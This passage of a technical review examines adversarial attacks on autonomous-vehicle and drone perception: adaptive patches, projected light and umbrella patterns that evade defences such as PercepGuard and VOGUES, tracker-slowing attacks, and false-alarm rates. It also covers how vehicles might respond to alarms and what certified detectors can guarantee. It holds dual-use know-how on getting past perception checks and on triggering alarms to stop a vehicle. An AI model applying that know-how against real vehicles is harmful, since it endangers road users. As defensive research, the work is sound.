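Muller and colleagues tested VOGUES, which compares tracked boxes with visible body or vehicle parts, against an attacker who could change any pixel by any amount. Such an attacker always succeeds, so they measured how strong the changes had to be. They report that the changes were 49.9% stronger than in non-adaptive attacks, or 21.9% stronger if VOGUES didn't check how the parts move. In their abstract, they write that adaptive attacks need changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier published attacks on trackers, but the paper doesn't show how they calculated that figure.

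The 49.9% may be a share of the full brightness range rather than a relative increase. Muller and colleagues also report that the adaptive attacks changed the average pixel by 127.27 of 255 brightness levels, which is 49.9% of the range. The margins of error match too, since 8.43 levels are 3.3% of the range. The paper also says that the motion test roughly doubles the required perturbation, which is true if the change rises from 21.9% to 49.9% of the range, but not if it rises from 1.22 to 1.50 times the non-adaptive level.

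If this reading is right, the adaptive attack changes the average pixel by half its full range, which would ruin most images. An earlier attack 30 times weaker would change it by about 4 levels, which fits the paper's description of ordinary attack noise as almost imperceptible. The 30-fold figure would then describe the difficulty of the attack better than the 49.9%.

Muller and colleagues argue that people would notice such a strong disturbance and that a driver could take over. But a driverless taxi has no driver to notice it, and Man and colleagues point out that nobody normally looks at the images an autonomous vehicle records.

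The stronger argument is that the attacker can't physically produce the disturbance. Muller and colleagues first tested this in 40 simulated videos, where they restricted the changes to surfaces a projector could reach but left its brightness unlimited. VOGUES detected only 10% of the attacks and another 5% failed to achieve their goal, so 85% succeeded. They then recorded 86 videos of adaptive attacks with real equipment. VOGUES detected every attack that achieved its original goal, because ambient light washed out part of the pattern and enough of the object's real parts remained visible.

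This protection therefore depends largely on the brightness of the projector. According to both teams, the light an attacker needs is proportional to the strength of the pattern, the ambient light and the square of the distance. At night, with an ambient level of 30 lux, a 300-lumen projector 2 metres away reached a tenth of the required strength. They estimate that an attacker would need a projector costing $13,000 at night and one costing $375,000, with 75,000 lumens, in daylight at 40,000 lux. By their own rule, however, the requirement in daylight at 2 metres is

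$$300 \times 10 \times \frac{40{,}000}{30} = 4 \text{ million lumens}$$

So the published estimate for daylight is far too low, and an attack by projector is even less practical than they suggest.

But printed patterns don't have this problem, because they get brighter along with everything around them. Neither the PercepGuard paper nor the VOGUES paper tested printed adaptive patterns, so the price of a bright projector is a poor guide to the cost of evading either check with them.

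Yu and colleagues argue that to evade PhySense, an attacker would have to change several physical characteristics of an object at once and over time, which would make the attack conspicuous. They also tested adaptive attackers and concluded that PhySense makes attacks much harder but is "not bulletproof". They measured its detection rate of over 99% on previously unseen attacks, which are a weaker test than attacks designed to evade it.

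### When the check is another learned model

A learned check can itself be vulnerable to adversarial examples. The verifier that looks for paint under a detected lane line is a small neural network, and Xu, Ju and Wagner tested it against attackers who also targeted it. It rejected 90% of the fake lanes, compared with 96% when the attackers ignored it. The attacker's two goals conflict, because the attacker has to move the detected line away from the paint while making bare asphalt look painted. However, these attacks were digital and could change each pixel only slightly, so the test doesn't show how the verifier would fare against a strong adaptive patch.

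SCEME, which checks whether the objects in an image belong together, did much worse. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attack that makes a detector classify a stop sign at a crossroads as a speed limit sign. SCEME has learned that speed limit signs seldom appear at crossroads, so it would raise an alarm. To avoid the alarm, an adaptive attacker also makes slight changes to the rest of the image until the internal features that SCEME examines match those of a scene where a speed limit sign would be normal, though the crossroads can still look the same to a person.

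In most tests, the attack fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and bypassed SCEME more than 80% of the time. If the second figure counts only attacks that fooled the detector, about 68% of attempts did both. SCEME had detected earlier attacks with an area under the ROC curve of over 0.95.

The result supports the paper's hypothesis that an attacker can mislead a detector and a check at the same time if neural networks both extract the context and judge it. But the test images were everyday photographs, and the attacker could slightly alter every pixel. Someone who attaches a patch to a sign can't change the road around it in the same way.

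Four of the six researchers who broke SCEME had also built it, so they knew the check well and this was not an outsiders' test. The team also considered an attacker who knows the design but not the trained parameters. Such an attacker trains a substitute and hopes that an attack on it also works on the original.

### An attack outside the check's scope

An attacker can get past a check by attacking something it doesn't test. Lou and colleagues used pieces of cardboard to make a parked car seem about to move. When they ran PercepGuard on 400 attacked scenes, it raised an alarm in four.

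The attack wasn't designed to evade PercepGuard. The detector still labels the car as a car, and its box shifts by a metre or less, so the label and the track agree. The 1% alarm rate is lower than PercepGuard's 5% false alarm rate on ordinary driving videos, so the four alarms raised during the attack may well have been false. PercepGuard also detected none of the hijacked tracks in the VOGUES tests.

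Lou and colleagues then built a check for the part of their attack that did break a physical rule. The parked car's estimated heading changed abruptly and sometimes reversed from one frame to the next. A car with wheelbase $L_w$, speed $v$ and maximum steering angle $\theta_{\max}$ can turn in a time $\Delta t$ by at most

$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L_w}$$

With values of 2.5 metres and 1 radian, a car that appears to move at 1 metre per second can turn by at most 18 degrees in half a second. If the heading changes by more than the limit in at least two frames, the check raises an alarm and replaces the suspicious values with predicted ones. It detected 178 of the 400 attacks (44.5%) and reduced the share of predicted paths that crossed the ego vehicle's planned path from 40% to 25%.

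The simple rule detected over 40 times as many attacks as PercepGuard because it tested the quantity that the attack disturbed. But Lou and colleagues tried it only on attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knew the rule could look for cardboard positions that shift the box without turning it so abruptly. An adaptive test would need to check whether there are fewer of these positions, and whether any of them still make the vehicle brake.

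### A person who seems to walk away

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) studies drones that use a camera to follow a person. The drone tries to keep the box around the person the same size. When the box shrinks, as it does when the person moves away, the drone flies closer. In the attack, the person being followed holds up an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracker lock onto a smaller area, so the drone comes too close.

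The researchers tested a basic version of the attack and one that also took the defences into account, measuring how often PercepGuard and VOGUES raised an alarm across four trackers. With the second version, PercepGuard's average detection rate fell from 60.7% to 2.8%, and to zero for one tracker. The 2.8% average is not far above its false alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary videos.

The basic attack often produced a box with the wrong shape for a pedestrian. The adaptive version produced a small, gradually shrinking box with a person's proportions. Suppose the drone is 12 metres from a person who is standing still, and the false box makes the person seem to walk away at 1.4 metres per second. The drone follows at the same speed. After five seconds it is only 5 metres from the person, but the box still indicates a distance of 12 metres. Pedestrians can plausibly walk away from a drone, so a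 check on the label and movement would not flag the box.

VOGUES held up better. Its average detection rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%, with the reduced rate varying from 32.4% to 77.9% depending on the tracker. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining alarms to how hard it is to mislead a separate object detector consistently across many frames.

An umbrella without an adversarial pattern also caused alarms in 66.3% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a person without an umbrella. On average, VOGUES raised more alarms for a harmless umbrella than for the adaptive attack. It seems to react mainly to hidden body parts, so adjusting it to tolerate umbrellas would probably make it miss more attacks as well.

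VOGUES still partly works at 52.4%. If the rates are shares of frames, as seems likely, it would raise repeated alarms on most flights lasting several seconds. The alarms would indicate that something unusual was happening, but not whether it was an attack.

Having to satisfy the checks reduced the attacks' success little, if at all. Xie and colleagues scored each attack by the share of frames in which the tracker confidently reported a small enough box inside the umbrella, averaged over a range of thresholds. Across the four trackers, the average score was 53.6% for attacks that ignored the checks, 57.3% for those adapted to PercepGuard and 48.0% for those adapted to VOGUES. The increase for PercepGuard comes mostly from one tracker and may be chance, but it gives no sign that satisfying the check makes the tracker harder to fool.

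VisionGuard, which predicts how the vehicle's own state should change, raised no alarm during a simulated attack on a drone at any setting tested, though some settings caused a false alarm on a normal flight. VisionGuard checks for sudden changes, but this attack pulls the drone in smoothly. The test used only one attacked flight and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long, which is too little to estimate a detection rate.

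### Do the drone results apply to cars?

The 2.8% and the designers' 99% come from tests in which the attacker had very different tasks. Man and colleagues required the attacker to make a car look like a pedestrian. In the drone test, the attacker only had to make a person look further away, with no change of label. Man and colleagues built PercepGuard to detect false labels, so the drone attack is largely outside its scope.

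Xie and colleagues also gave PercepGuard only the boxes from the last ten frames, without velocities, so the fairer comparison is with the 85.7% it achieved on real videos without them. With velocities, PercepGuard might have detected a fast approach, because if the drone flies forward at 5 metres per second and the box doesn't grow, the person would have to be running away at that speed. It probably wouldn't have detected an approach at walking pace.

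The changes to VOGUES were larger. Xie and colleagues had only one tracked object, so they compared its box with the detection that overlapped it most. This avoids false alarms from other people in the image, but it drops the rule that body parts without a tracked box are suspicious. The original motion model, trained on videos of both human activities and driving, was not public, so they trained a new one on human activity videos alone. The adapted version had a false alarm rate of 3.7% on ordinary videos, close to the original's 3.29%, so it seems to have worked normally when there was no umbrella.

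An umbrella might also fall outside VOGUES's threat model, which excludes disguises such as a camouflage suit because these can fool people too. Even without a pattern, an umbrella hides many of the parts that VOGUES needs. But an attacker isn't bound by a defence's threat model, and ordinary pedestrians carry umbrellas near cars.

Other test conditions also favoured the attacker. Xie and colleagues digitally inserted the adaptive patterns into videos of the same people and places they had used to design the patterns. For new people in new places, the average score of the version designed without regard to the checks fell from 53.6% to 34.0%. Their printed umbrellas did pull real drones outdoors, but those patterns weren't designed to evade the checks. The tests therefore show that a digital pattern can satisfy PercepGuard, but not whether a printed one can. In Man and colleagues' road tests,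 boxes became less steady when an attacker tried to control them, so a printed umbrella might trigger more alarms than the digital one did.

I would not use the 2.8% to predict how often PercepGuard would miss a car labelled as a pedestrian. The result is much better evidence about false distances. A vehicle that estimates distance from the size of a box could make the same mistake as the drone, and a check on labels would not prevent it.

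### Who tested what

The table lists the main results. Full knowledge means that the attacker knows the models and the check in detail.

| Defence | Tester | Attacker's knowledge | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, boxes only | Man and colleagues (designers) | Full | Digital patches, real driving videos | 85.7% to 98.7% detected |
| PercepGuard with velocities | Man and colleagues (designers) | Full | Digital patches, simulated driving | 99.4% detected, 72.7% if velocities are also false |
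| PercepGuard with velocities | Man and colleagues (designers) | Full | Screen and projector on vehicles | All detected, few attacks |
| PercepGuard | Lou and colleagues | Driving models, check ignored | Displaced boxes, recorded driving | 4 of 400 detected |
| PercepGuard, boxes only | Xie and colleagues | Full | Digital umbrella, drone videos | 2.8% detected |
| VOGUES | Muller and colleagues (designers) | Full | Digital, no limits | Attacker always succeeds |
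| VOGUES | Muller and colleagues (designers) | Full | Simulated driving, limited area, unlimited brightness | 10% detected |
| VOGUES | Muller and colleagues (designers) | Full | Real projector or screen | All detected |
| VOGUES, adapted | Xie and colleagues | Full | Digital umbrella, drone videos | 52.4% detected |
| PhySense | Yu and colleagues (designers) | Check known | Adaptive attacks | Harder to attack, "not bulletproof" |
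| Lane verifier | Xu, Ju and Wagner (designers) | Full | Digital, small pixel changes | 90% detected |
| SCEME | Yin and colleagues (mostly its designers) | Full or partial | Digital, everyday photographs | Bypassed in over 80% of attempts in most tests |
| VisionGuard | Xie and colleagues | Full | One simulated drone flight | No alarm |

The best results for the defences come from their designers, but designers have also reported poor ones. VOGUES detected 10% of attacks when the projector had unlimited brightness, and a team that included SCEME's designers broke SCEME. The choice of attack therefore explains more than whether the testers were insiders. Designers tend to choose the attack their check is meant to stop, while outsiders look for one it misses, as a real attacker would. So we can't use a high detection rate for one kind of attack to estimate how often attackers would succeed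 if they could choose any attack.

### What makes an attack harder

A check is most useful when the attacker can't succeed without producing evidence against the false label. A car labelled as a pedestrian has to travel at the speed of traffic to make the vehicle behind it brake on a fast road, and that is faster than any pedestrian moves. The attacker can change the shape of the car's box but can't slow the car down without giving up the fast-road attack. The person with the umbrella doesn't have this problem, because a slow approach by the drone serves the attacker's purpose. Nor does an attacker who uses a phantom in a mirror, because the phantom consists of real reflections.

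It also helps to take the evidence from a source that the attack doesn't affect. The ego vehicle's speed helped PercepGuard more than the relative velocity, which the boxes already partly revealed. In the umbrella example, a working range sensor would show that the person was 5 metres away, not 12. A second neural network analysing the same image provides weaker protection, since one pattern may fool both.

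If an attacker can alter all the evidence the checks use, only cost and physical limits can prevent an attack. These are real obstacles to using a projector in daylight, but anyone proposing a defence that relies on them has to show that cheaper methods also fail. VOGUES was not tested against large printed patterns, and the patterns that satisfy the checks in the drone attack were never printed. Both results would be more convincing with these tests.

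Several checks together should be harder to satisfy than one. To get past both PercepGuard and VOGUES, an attacker would have to produce a box that moves like a pedestrian and contains plausible body parts, and still draw the drone closer. Xie and colleagues adapted their patterns to one defence at a time, so we don't know whether a single pattern could satisfy both, or how much weaker its effect on the drone would be. Combining the two checks still wouldn't stop an attack like the one with the cardboard if the false movement is too small for either to detect.

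## What do false alarms and delays cost, and what should the vehicle do after an alarm?

If attacks are rare, almost every alarm is false, even when the check is good. The response to a single alarm therefore has to be mild enough to happen several times an hour and safe if the suspicious object is real. Slowing down a little and keeping the object as an obstacle of unknown class usually meets both conditions, but deleting the object or stopping in the road often doesn't. Very few experiments have tested any of these responses on a moving vehicle, even in simulation.

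### How many alarms are real

Suppose attackers manipulate a share $p$ of the objects that a vehicle meets, and a check has a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $f$. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

VOGUES had a false alarm rate of 1.78% in driving. At that rate, with 99% of attacks detected and one object in a million manipulated, about one alarm in 18,000 would be real. A vehicle that meets 200 objects an hour would have about 3.6 false alarms an hour and meet a manipulated object once in 5,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 35,600 false alarms and two real ones a day.

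The attack rate of one in a million is an assumption, since nobody knows how common such attacks would be. If attackers manipulated one object in a thousand, one alarm in 19 would be real. In either case, raising the detection rate to 100% would leave the share of real alarms almost unchanged. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about as low as the attack rate, and the existing tests are far too small to show a rate that low. Even if VOGUES had raised no false alarms in its 1,600 driving samples, its actual false alarm rate could still have been 0.19%.

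The calculation also assumes that the 1.78% applies to each object. Muller and colleagues instead counted samples from a driving dataset, and they counted a sample once however many alarms it had. Other papers count objects, frames or laser scans, and the choice of unit greatly changes the estimated number of alarms in an hour of driving.

| What the 1.78% counts | Cases per hour | False alarms per hour |
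|---|---|---|
| 40-second videos | 90 | 1.6 |
| Objects | 200 | 3.6 |
| Frames, at 10 per second | 36,000 | 641 |

PhySense's false alarm rate of about 5% is per object, which means about 10 false alarms an hour. ADoPT's 4.5% is per laser scan, which at ten scans per second means 1,620 an hour. The hourly counts differ by a factor of about 160, even though the percentages are similar. The number of separate incidents would differ by less, because false alarms in consecutive scans often have the same cause.

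Some false alarms are useful because they flag real perception errors that occur without an attack. In 8% of VOGUES's false alarms, the detector or tracker had made an error, for instance by losing a blurred object that the pose model still found.

### Waiting for several alarms

A system can wait for several alarms before it responds. Suppose it checks each object three times and responds only if all three checks raise an alarm. If false alarms are independent, it would respond in about 6 of every million attack-free cases, while its detection rate would fall only from 99% to 97%. About one in seven responses would then be to a real attack, compared with one in 18,000 if it responded to every alarm.

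But repeated false alarms about the same object are rarely independent. Many of VOGUES's false alarms occur in uneven light or when something partly hides the object, and both conditions are likely to last more than a few frames. If one false alarm in ten persists through all three checks, only about one in 1,800 responses is to a real attack.

Requiring three alarms out of five checks, rather than three in a row, means an attack can be detected even if some checks miss it. If a check detects an attack in only half of the frames, it raises three alarms in a row 12.5% of the time, but at least three out of five 50% of the time. If errors are independent, the false alarm rate is about ten times that of three in a row, but still only 55 in a million.

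Collecting the extra evidence takes time. At 10 frames per second, the third alarm comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and the fifth check comes 0.4 seconds after the first.

### What a delay costs

At 30 mph, a vehicle travels 1.3 metres in 0.1 seconds. This matters little if there is still plenty of room to brake. If the car starts braking $x$ metres too late to stop in time, however, it hits the obstacle at a speed of

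$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,a\,x}$$

where $a$ is the deceleration. With hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, starting 0.1 seconds too late means an impact at 9 mph, and 0.3 seconds means about 16 mph.

The table shows measured run times for three of the defences and how far a vehicle travels in that time at 30 mph.

| Defence | Time per check | Hardware | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD² | 0.16 milliseconds | Quadro RTX 5000 graphics card | 2 millimetres |
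| PhySense | 37 milliseconds | Server with an RTX 4090 graphics card | 0.5 metres |
| VOGUES | 71 milliseconds | Laptop with a GTX 1650 graphics card | 1.0 metre |

Muller and colleagues report that VOGUES runs at 23 frames per second, or one result every 43 milliseconds. The 71 milliseconds in the table is the sum of the times they give for its stages. Both figures can be right if VOGUES starts on the next frame before finishing the previous one. In that case, every alarm is about an image at least 71 milliseconds old.

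The first version of PhySense ran its main steps one after another and took about 70 milliseconds, half of it for texture analysis. Yu and colleagues then ran independent steps in parallel and overlapped the processing of consecutive frames, which reduced the average to 37 milliseconds. Sampling fewer regions of each object would save more time, but PhySense corrected 98.3% of labels with eight regions and 95.2% with one.

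In a simulation, PhySense hardly affected steering during normal driving. The vehicle followed a reference path with and without the defence, and the two trajectories differed by less than 3 centimetres on average in each direction. The test doesn't show whether an alarm would come early enough to prevent a crash.

These times may be longer in a vehicle, where the same computer also has to run the detector and the tracker. PhySense's texture analysis takes longer when the detector reports more objects, so an attacker could try to slow it down with false detections.

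### Attacks that slow down the tracker

The attack in *SlowTrack* (2023) exploits the tracker's tolerance of brief misses. It alters the camera images so that the detector reports many false objects, each of which can start a new track. Some of these tracks match later false detections, which keeps them from expiring. The tracker compares its tracks with every new detection, so its work grows with both numbers. If the detector keeps at most $D$ boxes per frame and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for $R$ frames, then

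$$\text{tracks} \approx R\,D, \qquad \text{comparisons per frame} \approx R\,D^2$$

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the tracker makes about 4 comparisons per frame in a scene with two pedestrians. If an attacker fills a limit of five boxes per frame with false objects and tracks last four frames, there are 20 tracks and about 100 comparisons per frame. The limit doesn't prevent this increase, because tracks accumulate over time.

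SlowTrack caused a high crash rate, but the paper says it is unclear whether the attack works in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) used a projector for a similar attack and measured an average delay of 2.5 seconds with 1,918 tracks. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels 33 metres in that time, more than twice its stopping distance with hard braking. Results like these may depend on the hardware and the model. Gu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation that questions how well several related attacks transfer between systems, although those attacks slow down the detector instead of the tracker.

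TrackShield, published in October 2026, limits the tracker's work in three ways. It always limits how many tracks and detections enter each comparison. If the number of tracks or the share of matches looks unusual, it also limits how many new tracks can start. If this happens in three of five frames, it deletes tracks that are new or poorly matched.

Gu and colleagues tested TrackShield on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The last two rows come from a separate accuracy test on the same pedestrian video, which contained 12,075 true boxes.

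| | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, TrackShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tracks | 20.5 | 1,677.7 | 1.8 |
| Average tracking time | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms | 6.27 ms |
| Total time, 99th percentile | 41.4 ms | 190.9 ms | 48.8 ms |
| Frames that took over 50 ms | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| True boxes missed | 3,860 | 8,263 | 12,047 |
| False boxes reported | 1,175 | 189,508 | 36 |

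TrackShield restored the speed but not the tracking. Under attack, the defended tracker found only 28 of the 12,075 true boxes, fewer than the undefended one. One reason is that TrackShield deletes every new track while the alarm continues. It also admits the detections with the highest confidence first, so confident false detections can probably displace real ones. Gu and colleagues say they put timely output before accuracy, and argue that this gives other parts of the system a chance to respond. Those parts can respond properly only if TrackShield also passes them the alarm. Otherwise, the planner receives an almost empty list of objects and may treat the road as clear.

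TrackShield also shows how false alarms can degrade tracking. Without an attack, it lowered the tracking score (MOTA) only from 57.57 to 56.51 at the default threshold. At a more sensitive threshold, it responded in 99.8% of attack-free frames, and the score fell to 17.43 because the tracker kept deleting the tracks of real people.

An adaptive attacker can't exceed the limit on comparisons, which was 564 pairs per frame in the speed test. But Gu and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to avoid the three-of-five vote, attacks with small perturbations, or attacks on steps the limit doesn't cover, such as comparing the appearance of detected people. With a tracker that includes this step, TrackShield reduced the tracking time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame, and the step took up almost all of the remaining time.

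### Why the right response depends on the attack

A check that compares LiDAR and camera detections can raise the same alarm in two situations that call for opposite responses. If the LiDAR detects a car ahead and the camera doesn't, the car may be a phantom made of false laser points, in which case the vehicle should drive on. It may also be a real car that an attacker has hidden from the camera, in which case the vehicle should brake.

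The table compares six responses for a phantom car, a hidden pedestrian and a false alarm about a real car.

| Response | Phantom car | Hidden pedestrian | Real car, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the object | Drives on, correctly | No object to ignore | May hit the car |
| Keep it as an unknown obstacle | Brakes for nothing | Brakes, if the check gives a position | Brakes as usual |
| Correct its label | No correct label exists | No label to correct | May give the car a wrong label |
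| Switch to another sensor | Helps if that sensor is unaffected | Helps if that sensor detects the pedestrian | Stops using a working sensor |
| Slow down | Loses a few seconds | Gains time to find the pedestrian | Loses a few seconds |
| Stop safely | Stops for nothing | Avoids a crash if there is time | Blocks traffic |

Ignoring an object is the riskiest response. Let $q$ be the probability that the object is real despite the alarm. Ignoring it has the lower expected cost only if

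$$q\,C_{\text{crash}} < (1-q)\,C_{\text{brake}}$$

where $C_{\text{crash}}$ is the cost of hitting a real object and $C_{\text{brake}}$ the cost of braking for nothing. If a crash is 1,000 times as costly, $q$ has to be below about 0.1%. With one alarm in 18,000 caused by an attack, $q$ is above 99.99%. Detectors also report phantoms without an attack, which lowers $q$, but hardly by enough for a single alarm to justify deleting the object. Stronger evidence can, for instance if most laser beams pass straight through the supposed car. A graded score is therefore more useful than a simple alarm, and Muller and colleagues plan one for VOGUES.

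Keeping the object as an unknown obstacle works well when only the label is in doubt. If the detector labels the car ahead as a pedestrian, the planner can drop the label but keep the position and speed. It still has an object 15 metres ahead moving at 30 mph, so it doesn't need to brake hard. The tracker must also keep the object's motion history, which Uber's system discarded whenever the class changed.

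If the detector misses a hidden pedestrian, the system has to add the pedestrian as an obstacle before the vehicle can avoid them. VOGUES can use the unmatched body parts to locate the pedestrian in the image. AD² only classifies the whole image as attacked or clean, so its alarm can prompt the vehicle to slow down or switch to another sensor but can't identify what to avoid.

Correcting the label helps if the correction is usually right, as PhySense's was for attacked objects. But PhySense also has a false alarm rate of about 5%. If one object in a million were attacked, a vehicle that always accepted PhySense's label would change about 10 correct labels an hour and fix an attacked one about every 5,000 hours. Most of the wrong changes would only label cars as trucks or trucks as cars, and PhySense might also fix some of the detector's ordinary mistakes.

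Slowing down after an alarm adds little travel time if alarms are rare. Going from 30 to 20 mph shortens the stopping distance under hard braking from 15 to 7 metres. Driving at the lower speed for ten seconds delays the vehicle by about 3 seconds, so 3.6 false alarms an hour would add 12 seconds. With 641 alarms an hour spread over the drive, the vehicle would be at the lower speed nearly all the time.

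Muller and colleagues suggest more cautious driving after one alert and handing control to a human driver after several in a row. A driverless taxi would need another fallback, such as pulling over. Stopping in the lane risks a rear-end crash, as in the mirror attack.

### Alarms that an attacker wants

An attacker can use the defence to stop the vehicle. Triggering an alarm is easier than evading a check, because the attacker only has to create a mismatch between the detector and the check. In the drone tests, even an ordinary umbrella was usually enough to trigger VOGUES.

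Yu and colleagues tried three adaptive attack strategies against PhySense. With the best strategy, 12% of the patterns got past the defence at least once. The second reached 7% and the third never succeeded. The failed patterns often misled both the detector and PhySense, but in different ways. Catching these patterns is a success for the defence, but if the vehicle stops at every alarm, an attacker who wants to block the road also succeeds. Attackers usually create a phantom car to make the vehicle brake, so stopping when the defence detects one also gives them what they want. If the vehicle always stops, a higher detection rate would make such attacks more reliable.

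A single suspicious object shouldn't cause a stronger reaction than a real object in the same place would. The vehicle could slow down after the first alarm and stop only if a second, independent measurement also indicates danger. This wouldn't prevent all disruption, since anyone can stop a cautious vehicle by standing in front of it.

Triggered alarms are more dangerous if the vehicle responds by discarding information. While TrackShield's strongest response is active, the tracker deletes every new track, so it may never track a pedestrian who steps into the road at that moment. An attacker might cause this by keeping the alarm active, though Gu and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

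### Has an alarm ever prevented a crash?

Few closed-loop tests show a defence changing what the vehicle does. The clearest example is the MirrorGuard simulation, in which deleting the reflected points prevented all the stops and crashes that the original mirror attack had caused. Perception Simplex, a design with a separate safety layer for missed obstacles, also acts on the vehicle's braking. VOGUES only raises alerts. Sahu and colleagues left connecting AD² to a backup controller, which could for example park the car, to future work.

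*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) gives further evidence that a response can help. It tested safeguards that change how emergency braking and adaptive cruise control react to perception errors. Requiring an obstacle to persist before the vehicle reacts reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. When perception missed objects on a motorway, a cautious fallback policy reduced the collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4%. With all safeguards active, collisions fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%. The smaller reduction in false braking may mean that the cautious policy caused some needless braking. These results support waiting and caution as responses, but they don't show how well an alarm from a physical consistency check would trigger them.

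*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested both kinds of attack in closed-loop simulation, on vehicles that share their detections with each other. In the first, false data moved a car from the next lane into the ego vehicle's path, and the vehicle braked needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads. In the second, false data moved a stopped car out of the path, and the vehicle braked late in 4 of 10 drives. The defence PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 runs, including the nine in which the attack had failed, but an alarm does not by itself prevent a crash. If the vehicle had braked at every alarm, it would have braked on all 12 clear roads instead of 9, but it might also have braked in time in the ten drives with a stopped car.

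## What can be guaranteed about the whole system?

Researchers can prove that a detector will find certain objects whatever an attacker prints on a small patch. They can also prove that combining enough independent models gives nearly perfect accuracy, and that a vehicle will stop in time if its perception error stays below a limit. Each proof depends on an assumption that the others don't establish, so together they don't prove that a vehicle under attack is safe.

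### Certificates for one detector

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) defends against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates whether each part of the image contains an object. If the second network finds an object where the detector finds none, DetectorGuard raises an alarm.

The proof works because each feature in the second network depends on only a small region of the image, $r = 33$ pixels wide. If neighbouring regions are $s$ pixels apart, a patch $p$ pixels wide can affect at most

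$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. For a 32-pixel patch and a spacing of 8 pixels, that is 8 by 8, or 64 of the 2,136 features in an image from the KITTI driving dataset. The network counts negative evidence as zero, so the worst an attacker can do is erase the evidence in those 64 features. To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal erase this evidence for every possible patch position in turn and check that enough remains. If it does, no patch of that size can hide the object without an alarm, even if the attacker knows the whole defence.

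*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removes the patch without knowing where it is. It divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and covers each side of each line in turn, which makes 120 partly covered images. It then runs an ordinary detector on the uncovered part of each image. If a line doesn't cross the patch, covering the side that contains the patch removes it completely. ObjectSeeker merges the boxes from all these images, so it can report the object instead of raising an alarm.

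The table shows the share of objects that each defence certifies against one square patch, depending on where the attacker may put it. VOC and COCO are collections of everyday photographs. Xiang and colleagues ran the second test of DetectorGuard for comparison.

| Defence | Images | Patch size | Far from object | Close to object | Over object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | KITTI | 0.6% of image | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
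| DetectorGuard | VOC | 1% of image | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker | VOC | 1% of image | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| ObjectSeeker | COCO | 1% of image | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

The last column matters most for patterns on stop signs and T-shirts, and it also gives ObjectSeeker's result for an attacker who may put the patch anywhere. In the driving images, DetectorGuard certified only about one object in 48 against such a patch. Even a detector that never erred on clean images would not have raised this share, so the second network is the limiting factor.

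These shares are lower limits, since a defence may still find an object that it can't certify. The test is also severe for small objects, which a patch can cover completely. More than 44% of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch that Xiang and Mittal used.

One advantage of the certificates over tests with printed patches is that they cover any pixel values in the patch, so lighting and printing quality make no difference. However, the patch takes up more of the image as the vehicle approaches. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square patch covering 1% of the area is 144 pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a half-metre patch reaches that size at 3.5 metres, but a 2-metre display on the back of a lorry reaches it at 14 metres.

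A second patch also weakens the result. Against two patches that each cover 0.5% of the image, ObjectSeeker's share for patches over the object fell to 5.1%. Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 pairs of patch positions, so this figure is an estimate rather than a certificate.

### From a detected object to a safe stop

In these results, an object counts as found if a box covers any part of it. Suppose a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 15 metres ahead and appears 113 pixels tall, but the box covers only the upper half. If the system calculates distance from the height of the box, it places the pedestrian 30 metres away. At 30 mph, the vehicle has to brake hard immediately, but the planner calculates that it has 15 metres to spare. The vehicle therefore brakes too late and hits the pedestrian, even though the certificate holds.

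Xiang and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, an overlap (IoU) above 0.5. ObjectSeeker then certified about 50% of the objects in VOC, but only against patches far from the object. A box slightly more than half as tall as the pedestrian would still meet this criterion.

Each certificate also applies to only one image, while a tracker may need several detections in a row. Xiang and Mittal left video to future work. Certification requires the object's true box, so researchers can certify objects only in labelled test images. A vehicle on the road can't check whether the pedestrian ahead is a certified object.

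DetectorGuard's guarantee has a further gap, because an alarm also counts as success. After an alarm, DetectorGuard outputs no boxes, and Xiang and Mittal suggest giving control back to the driver. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it would be left without a list of objects. DetectorGuard also raised false alarms on 1.7% of attack-free KITTI images. At 10 images per second, that rate would produce about 600 false alarms an hour.

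ObjectSeeker has no alarms to respond to, but it runs the detector on 120 extra images. With eight graphics cards and other optimisations, Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per image.

### Combining models with different errors

A second kind of guarantee comes from combining models that check different facts about an object. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of guarantee for KEMLP, which uses logical rules to connect a main classifier with simpler models.

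A permissive model looks for something that is sufficient for the label. For example, if a sign carries the word "STOP", it is a stop sign. A preventative model looks for something necessary, such as the octagonal shape. Finding an octagon doesn't prove that the sign is a stop sign, but its absence is evidence against the label. Two rates describe the quality of each model:

| | Permissive model (finds the word "STOP") | Preventative model (finds an octagon) |
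|---|---|---|
| Truth rate $\alpha$ | How often it finds the word on a stop sign | How often it finds no octagon on another sign |
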